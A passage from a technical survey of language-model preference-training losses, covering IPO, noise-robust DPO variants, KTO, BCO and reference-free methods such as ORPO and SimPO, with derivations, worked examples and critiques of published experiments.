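A preference dataset doesn't contain the quantities on the right, because each one is an average over many opponents. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a learner can use the recorded label instead: fitting $h_\pi$ by least squares to $1/\tau$ when $y$ won and to 0 when it lost has the same solution. Each pair enters twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target is $1/\tau$. With the loser first, the target is 0. Since reversing the order only changes the sign of $h_\pi$, the two squared errors average to

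$$\tfrac12\big[(h-\tfrac1\tau)^2 + h^2\big] = \big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2},$$

and dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. Datasets that pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, such as Olmo 3's, do not meet this condition.

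If the policy's log-ratios are 1 for the preferred response and −2 for the dispreferred one, $h$ is 3. At a tau of 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is 4, and training increases $h$. If $h$ were 7, the loss would also be 4, but training would decrease $h$. Multiplying $h$ by tau gives the margin in DPO's implicit reward, and IPO's target for that margin is always 0.5. At this target, the weight on DPO's gradient is still 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start of training, so DPO keeps increasing the margin where IPO would stop.

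### Two responses, worked through

Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference model and $\mu$ both give each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers A. A random draw from $\mu$ is B half the time, and A is then always preferred. The other half of the time the draw is also A, which counts as an even chance. A is therefore preferred to a random draw with probability 3/4, and B is preferred to one with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the optimal log-ratio margin is $0.5/\tau$ and the optimal IPO policy generates A with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$.

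The same calculation for less certain preferences gives the ideal probability of writing A:

| Share who prefer A | DPO, beta 1 | IPO, tau 1 | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, tau 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.983 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.999999 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.993 |

IPO stays closer to the reference model in every row, so setting tau and beta to the same number isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. The table also assumes that training uses the true shares. With one label per pair, the recorded share is always 1, and IPO applies the target from the last row to every pair. It limits the effect of misleading labels but doesn't identify them.

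### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the losses on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed actions without a prompt. Their first policy had three actions, with one adjustable score each, and the dataset had three labels: A over B, B over C, and A over C. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of tau and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO always ended up choosing A with near certainty, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as tau rose.

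"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which one action, C, never wins. It reports that DPO drives C's probability to zero at every tau, while IPO lowers it only gradually. This case is closer to language-model data, where a response usually appears only once, so a losing response has no wins. But the dataset printed for the experiment contains only A over B and B over A. Neither loss could change C's score on that data, so the printed dataset is probably a mistake.

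The last problem had four actions with partly cyclic preferences. D beat each of the others 75% of the time. A beat B 99% of the time but usually lost to C and D. At a tau of 0.1, IPO chose D and DPO chose A. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure. That choice is puzzling because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks actions by their total wins, and D has the most. Uneven sampling or unfinished training might explain the result.

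Azar and colleagues conclude that these experiments are "sufficient to prove" IPO's advantage on sampled preferences, which is too strong, although they also call for tests on language models. In the three-label problem, training drew each label about 54,000 times. By contrast, Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO for five passes over its data, and validation loss was usually lowest after the first. At that point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs for which the reference model gave the dispreferred response the higher probability. A run that stops there is very far from giving every dispreferred response a probability of zero. The deterministic-preference argument is right about the limit that minimizing the DPO loss approaches, but ordinary training may never get close to it.

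### Objections to IPO

IPO controls only the relative probabilities of two responses, not their absolute probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that if the data leave out a response, infinitely many policies minimize the loss, and some of them produce the missing response nearly always. They also prove that the solution is unique when $\mu$ can produce every response that the reference model can. No finite dataset contains all those responses, so in practice IPO shares this weakness with DPO.

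Another objection is that a fixed target may be too small to correct the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the dispreferred response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favors it. When $\tau = 0.1$, IPO shifts the odds toward the preferred response by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the dispreferred response as the preferred one, the trained policy will still be about seven times as likely to write it. Chen and colleagues suggest a larger margin that depends on $\tau$, or one that varies with the reference model's error on each pair.

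Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of training. The IPO objective is meant to improve responses while keeping the model near the reference model, and correcting every ranking would often mean moving far from it. Some of these "wrong" rankings also result only from differences in response length. Chen and colleagues themselves don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes existing DPO methods more broadly for interpolating poorly between the reference model and human preferences, and proposes another loss.

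### Assuming that some labels are wrong

A developer can keep the Bradley–Terry model instead of changing the objective, and assume that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found 20–40% noise in preference data, whether people or language models labeled it.

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, gives each label partial weight in both directions. Writing $m$ for DPO's margin in implicit reward, the loss on a pair is

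$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The gradient of conservative DPO has the weight $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is zero when the margin $m$ equals $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. For an assumed error rate of 10%, this margin is 2.2, and training lowers any margin above it. Conservative DPO therefore has a finite target, like IPO. IPO's target of 0.5 corresponds to an assumed error rate of 38%, near the top of the range in *ROPO*.

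Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the result. Their robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels when averaged over random flips. Suppose 80% of careful labelers prefer A but 10% of labels are flipped, so 74% of the recorded labels favor A. Given many labels, DPO would learn a 74% preference for A, conservative DPO 69% and robust DPO the correct 80%. The correction makes the estimate noisier, and by their analysis robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO on clean labels. That is 1.6 times at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%.

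On a pair with a single label, robust DPO makes DPO's problem of unbounded margins worse. The weight on its gradient is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which stays above $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ however large the margin $m$ becomes, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. The method therefore depends on other, similar pairs to limit the margin. The theory for robust DPO rules out unbounded margins by assuming bounded parameters.

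Their experiments nonetheless favor robust DPO. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. On a dialogue dataset with no added noise, Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses improved by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

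The movie-review task suits an aggressive method, because more positive text is always better and the score doesn't penalize drift from the reference model. The noise was also random, whereas real labeling errors probably cluster on difficult pairs. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and adversarial feedback as sources of noise, and a single error rate can't describe them all.

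### Online IPO as a game

Offline IPO has a further peculiarity: its ideal policy depends on which opponents the dataset happens to contain. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If 80% of the responses in the data are B, A looks best simply because it beats B. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, removed this dependence by drawing both responses from the current policy and having a trained preference model judge them. The loss stays the same, and its solution now satisfies

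$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \pi)/\tau\big).$$

The policy appears on both sides, so it is the best reply to itself in a game where two players each choose a policy. Each player earns the probability that the judge prefers its response, minus its own KL penalty and plus its opponent's. The policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With a uniform reference model, the equilibrium for the circular preferences above is to write A, B and C equally often. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update is the same as the update from self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself.

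Online DPO generally lacks this property. With only two responses, its solution matches the equilibrium only if preferences are evenly split. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the usual RLHF solution is still a stationary point of online DPO, so the difference matters most if you doubt that a single reward can describe people's preferences.

Online IPO loses much of the simplicity of direct preference methods because it needs a preference model and fresh samples throughout training. Calandriello and colleagues tested it on news summarization with a 770-million-parameter policy, and a PaLM 2 judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's in 61% of comparisons. They note that they tested only one task and one small policy.

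## Learning from single responses labelled good or bad

DPO, IPO and their noise-corrected versions need two responses to the same prompt, but a chatbot's users usually see one answer, which they may mark thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude collect feedback this way. The two labels rarely arrive in equal numbers. When Jung and colleagues counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down in HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, only 39% of the labels were positive.

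DPO's derivation also does not work for single responses, because the intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore needs another basis for comparison. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took one from behavioral economics and named their method Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO).

### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

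Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people judge uncertain outcomes such as gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point (diminishing sensitivity), and a loss weighs more than an equal gain (loss aversion). In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money in 1992, the median person values a gain of $z$ at $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of $z$ at $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. A gain of \$100 is then worth 57.5, a gain of \$200 105.9, and a loss of \$100 −129.5.

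Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of "human-aware losses" (HALOs) with the same outline. A loss belongs to the class if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\, v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C.$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, possibly rescaled, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. The value function $v$ must be non-decreasing, and the coefficient $a$ must be nonzero. Only $r_\theta$ and $Q$ may depend on the two models.

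DPO fits this form if we treat the dispreferred response as part of the prompt and put all of $Q$'s probability on it, which makes that response the reference point. The expression inside $v$ is then DPO's margin, and setting $v = \log\sigma$ and $a = -1$ gives DPO's loss.

The definition requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion, and DPO's $\log\sigma$ has only loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs (DPO and an offline variant of PPO) with two methods outside the class, on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs matched or beat the others at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The four methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that being a HALO is what helps. The offline PPO variant used a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred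 one, and it did as well as DPO on all models except the largest. This suggested that a plain good-or-bad signal might be enough.

### The KTO loss

KTO starts from the log-ratio, which is DPO's implicit reward before multiplication by beta, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

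The value of a response depends on its label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label. The logistic function replaces the power of 0.88, which is numerically unstable in training, and it flattens out in both directions.

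In principle, the KL divergence makes up for the missing second response. For an optimal policy, subtracting it cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$, so $\beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ equals the response's true reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. In the earlier three-response example with a beta of 1, A's implicit reward was 0.45 and the KL divergence was 0.19. The difference, 0.26, is A's true reward of 1 minus the policy's average reward of 0.74.

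Measuring the KL divergence would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's response (the last prompt takes the first response), averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

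Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people often chose them as clearly good or bad examples, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. They acknowledge that their estimate of the reference point is biased. It is also a single number for the whole batch, so a prompt with only poor answers gets the same reference point as one with only good answers, and the exact cancellation is lost.

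Suppose four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 5, −1, 3 and 1, so that $\hat z_0$ is 2, and let beta be 0.1 and both weights 1. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 12 has value $\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.731$ and loss 0.269. An undesirable response with a log-ratio of −3 has value $\sigma(0.1 \times 5) = 0.622$ and loss 0.378. If training raised every log-ratio by 3, mismatched pairs included, $\hat z_0$ would rise to 5 and both losses would stay the same. To reduce the loss, the policy has to make good responses more likely without making everything else in the batch more likely too. (The optimizer treats $z_0$ as a constant, so it can't reduce the loss by changing $z_0$ directly.)

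To correct for an imbalance between $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights that keep $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ would be 10 to 15. They found this range by experiment, and it gives gains at least as much weight as losses, the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest giving losses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles, so prospect theory is better seen as the source of the loss's shape than as evidence for it.

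### Which examples drive training

Write $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. The gradient of KTO's loss on one example is

$$\pm\,\beta\,\lambda_y\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with a minus sign for desirable responses, whose probability training raises, and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The product $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ peaks at $u = 0$ and vanishes in both directions. DPO's weight on a pair with margin $u$ vanishes only when the pair is already well separated in the right order:

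| $u$ | KTO weight, one response | DPO weight, a pair with margin $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If a response labelled desirable has $u = -5$, the policy has come to treat it as very bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such a response may well be mislabelled, and that KTO avoids fitting noise by nearly ignoring it. But KTO also ignores correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn, so it may underfit. To remedy this, they suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data.

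This protection is absent at the start of training, when every example, including mislabeled ones, has $u = 0$ and the largest possible weight. A wrong label loses influence only after updates from other examples have pushed its response far in the direction opposite to the label. At a beta of 0.1, $u = -5$ requires a log-ratio 50 below the reference point.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model is twice as likely to write B. At a beta of 1, DPO's ideal policy still writes B 57% of the time. KTO with equal weights raises A's share at every step, and they present this as a better worst case. In their derivation, however, A's share keeps rising past 60%, and even past 90%, so in the limit a 60–40 split leads to the same policy as a unanimous preference. IPO was designed to prevent this kind of collapse, whereas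 in KTO only the shrinking gradient and the end of training limit it.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested KTO by splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on three public preference datasets, then used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the responses that would have served as SFT targets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

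The largest gap between KTO and DPO came from a 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT version of Zephyr-β, trained for one pass over the UltraFeedback dataset. It scored 39.0% on GSM8K before either method, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO also scored higher than DPO on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (52.6% to 44.1%), but lower on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 to 36.5). When KTO training used only one response from each pair, the model still scored 50.0% on GSM8K.

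*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tested whether KTO was benefiting from hidden pairs in its training data. In one test, discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama 7B and raising their weight $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 still produced a model that outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. In another, Mistral 7B was trained on the OpenAssistant dataset with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO, but these differences are within the margin of error. With human judges, the gap between full-data KTO and DPO was larger (72.9% to 62.1%, over 214 comparisons each) and statistically significant.

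Skipping SFT before KTO worked only for larger models. Llama 13B and 30B did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Models trained with DPO but without SFT wrote much longer responses and tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues derived an unpaired loss from DPO itself. Let $a$ and $b$ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Then

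$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b),$$

because $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})$ equals $1 + e^{-(a-b)}$ plus the positive terms $e^{-a} + e^{b}$. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss for a classifier that labels the first response 1 and the second 0, and each of its terms involves only one response. Reducing it therefore lowers a ceiling on DPO's loss.

The classifier's loss can be far above the DPO loss it bounds. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 1.36. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both rewards leaves DPO's loss unchanged, and the extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards. Here the midpoint is 2, which lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) sets $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, and smooths it over training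 steps. The theorem gives only limited support for BCO on truly unpaired data, because there is no DPO loss to bound and one $\delta$ can't be the midpoint for every prompt.

BCO differs from KTO in two ways. Its weight on a desirable example is $\sigma(-u)$, as in the DPO column of the table but with $u$ measured from $\delta$, so it still gives a large weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong. Its reference point can also be negative. Jung and colleagues argue that the average implicit reward on the training data has to fall as the policy learns, and that KTO's floor at zero hinders this. In their KTO run on Llama 3.1 8B, $\hat z_0$ fell to zero early and the policy stayed much closer to the reference model than it did with DPO or BCO.

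The comparison used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. On two paired datasets, KTO beat SFT but generally fell short of DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. On HelpSteer2, BCO beat DPO on all four models, and KTO beat DPO only on the small ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 23.4% with KTO, 26.0% with DPO and 28.6% with BCO. All three methods lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

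These results weaken the claim that KTO matches or beats DPO, but the settings did not favor KTO. Jung and colleagues used learning rates between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's learning rate in most of their own experiments, but they advise starting KTO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 10 to 25 times the rates Jung and colleagues used. They also predicted that $\hat z_0$ would approach zero after SFT on the desirable responses, and most of Jung and colleagues' runs began with that kind of SFT. For HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues report raising KTO's weight on undesirable examples to 1.58. Undesirable examples were already the majority, so this would have worsened the imbalance, unless they meant the weight on desirable examples.

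The two groups also disagree about the value function. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's logistic value with its logarithm, which restores the gradient on badly misjudged examples, scores fell by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. That variant kept KTO's reference point, so BCO's better results may come from its $\delta$ rather than the logarithm.

### Later tests and uses

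Researchers have since used KTO mainly where comparison pairs are hard to get. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) describes it as well suited to asymmetric games such as werewolf, for which such pairs are hard to build. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it with labels obtained by running code, and *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to query suggestions in on-device assistants. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to diffusion language models. This adoption supports the claim that KTO is convenient, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the results.

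Comparisons with plain SFT have been less favourable to KTO. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 4,830 positive and 2,143 negative examples. In the positive examples, the model answered correctly with reasoning but wrongly without it, and in the negative examples it answered wrongly with reasoning but correctly without it. On Qwen3 8B, KTO beat SFT by about one point on two factual question sets, NQ-Open (35.5% to 34.4%) and SciQ (69.3% to 68.2%), but scored four points lower on a test of long factual answers. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO did worse than SFT on both question sets, scoring 28.5% on SciQ compared with 36.1% for SFT. Wang and colleagues got better results with a version of KTO that gives different weights to different reasoning steps.

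In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested KTO and BCO on data where the negative label doesn't really mean "bad". They treated one user's past writing as desirable and other users' writing as undesirable. With Mistral 7B, both methods scored below SFT in all five tasks on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's real text. On news headlines and paper titles, they also scored below the model from which their training began. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the loss penalizing what other users' texts share with the target user's, such as how to write a competent headline, along with the differences in style. Their correction, which subtracts an estimate of the shared part from the negative loss, beat SFT on every task.

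Ma and colleagues also found a weakness in how BCO handles label imbalance. BCO's formula weights the two labels equally in $\delta$, but they report that the standard way to estimate $\delta$ averages rewards over the whole batch, which shifts it toward the average reward of the more common label. With 1.5 negative examples per positive one and little data from the target user, their own method performed worse than SFT when it used this estimate. Keeping a separate running average for each label fixed the problem.

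All these later experiments started from models that had already gone through fine-tuning, so they leave open whether KTO can replace SFT.

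## Losses that need no reference model: from SLiC and RRHF to ORPO and SimPO

KTO and BCO don't need preference pairs, but they still compare the policy with a frozen reference model. Other methods use pairs without a reference model and score a response by the policy's own log-probability. They use less memory and computing time, but they lose the term that ties the policy to its starting point.

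In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight GPUs and found that leaving out the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%. These savings are modest and close to the estimates given earlier. Meng et al. also note that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if it ran the reference model separately. These losses are therefore worth using mainly if they produce better models.

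DPO's margin shows what the reference model contributes. Written out, it is

$$\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair, and it makes every pair start with a margin of zero, even if one response is much longer or less natural than the other. Without it, a pair starts with the gap the SFT model gives it. Training then has the most effect on pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly and little effect on those it already ranks correctly by a wide gap.

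### Two methods from just before DPO

SLiC-HF and RRHF both appeared in the spring of 2023, shortly before DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimized

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{sft}} \mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge loss. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability gap is constant until the preferred response leads by $\delta$, then zero. They set $\delta$ to 1, so the gradient vanishes once the preferred response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target $y_{\mathrm{sft}}$, which can be a human-written answer or the best of the model's own samples. It is meant to keep the policy near the SFT model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without a second copy of the weights. It is an inexact substitute because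 it keeps one recorded answer probable but does not directly limit changes to the rest of the distribution.

Zhao and colleagues tested the loss on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They trained one version directly on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from other models. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. For the other version, they sampled eight summaries per post from the SFT model and ranked them with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the same comparisons. This version converged reliably. They suspect training on other models' text caused the direct version's problem.

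The ranking model scored the SFT model's summaries above the human-written ones 45% of the time, compared with 83% for the best checkpoint of the direct version and 86% for the sampled version. The human ratings are more informative, because the ranking model was also used to choose the sampled version's training pairs. Raters preferred the sampled version to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. But its summaries were somewhat longer (37 words to 33), and among summaries of similar length the two models did about equally well.

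RRHF, which Yuan and colleagues published the same spring, also combines a hinge loss with a supervised term. As Meng and colleagues write it for a single pair, the loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; -\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. RRHF thus compares average log-probabilities per token instead of totals, which is length normalization. It has no margin, so the ranking term vanishes as soon as the preferred response has the higher average. The same ranking term extends to lists of several responses, with the supervised term applied to the best one.

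### CPO: a uniform reference model

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for machine translation, follows from DPO in two steps. Suppose first that the reference model gives every possible response the same probability. The second bracket in DPO's margin is then zero, and only the policy's log-probabilities remain. Adding a supervised term on the preferred response gives the CPO loss:

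$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

A uniform reference model is a very poor model of language, since it assigns a good translation no higher probability than a string of random tokens. The supervised term partly compensates by keeping good text probable. But it doesn't correct for length, and total log-probability nearly always favors the shorter response.

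### ORPO: one stage instead of two

SLiC-HF starts from an SFT model, but Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed merging SFT and preference training into a single stage that starts from the pretrained model. In the experiment that motivated this, they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of rated conversations, and the log-probability of the dispreferred responses rose along with that of the preferred ones. SFT teaches the model to write dialogue in general, good or bad, so they added a penalty for dispreferred responses.

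Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) starts from the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, $p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$. It turns this into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

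The first term is the SFT loss. The second is a logistic loss on the log of the odds ratio.

Hong and colleagues prefer odds to plain probabilities because a model at this stage has not yet learned the domain, and a strong penalty on dispreferred responses would also suppress useful text in them. If the preferred response has a $p$ of 0.6, the $p$ of the dispreferred response must fall to 0.08 for the log of the probability ratio to reach 2, but only to 0.17 for the log of the odds ratio to do so. The loss on the odds ratio therefore levels off sooner.

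The odds loss is sometimes harsher than the probability-ratio loss. With $p$ at 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the dispreferred one, the odds loss pushes the dispreferred response's log-probability down with a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the probability ratio. Once the dispreferred response's $p$ has fallen to 0.17, the weights are 0.14 and 0.22. The odds loss can be harsher because the gradient of log-odds is the gradient of $\log p$ divided by $1-p$, so each response's gradient is larger when the response is already likely. (Hong and colleagues write at one point that this factor amplifies gradients when the likelihood is low, which is backwards.) When both probabilities are small, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the two losses behave almost identically.

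In the ORPO paper's test on UltraFeedback, training with the probability ratio quickly pushed the log-probability of dispreferred responses below −4, while with the odds ratio this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. Both runs used the same settings, so a probability ratio with a smaller weight might have behaved just as well.

### The ORPO experiments

Hong and colleagues first compared ORPO with DPO on OPT models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, ORPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons at the smallest size, 49% at the middle size and 71% at the largest. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 49%, 51% and 58%. The researchers took this to mean that ORPO's advantage grows with scale, but three small models are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers ran DPO only at a beta of 0.1.

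For larger models, they trained only on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs, and reported AlpacaEval 2 scores. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) scored 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B scored 9.4% with ORPO, while Meta's own chat version, trained with RLHF, scored 5.0%. When they trained Llama 2 7B with SFT and then DPO, they could not evaluate its output. That suggests a faulty baseline, since Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained the same model with DPO without such trouble. Mistral 7B scored 11.3% with ORPO, or 12.2% on a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr-β, built from the same base model with SFT and DPO, scored 11.0%, and the differences are about the size of the standard errors.

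The weight $\lambda$ affects how ORPO changes the probabilities of responses. At 0.1, the value used for the Mistral models, preferred responses became more likely and dispreferred ones did not become less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. The higher weight also lowered MT-Bench scores in mathematics, reasoning and extraction and raised them in roleplay and the humanities.

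ORPO can run without a separate SFT stage, but when Meng and colleagues included it in their comparison, they got better results by starting it from an SFT model than from the pretrained model.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the supervised term as well. Its score for a response, $s_\theta(x,y)$, is beta times the average log-probability per token, and its loss is

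$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

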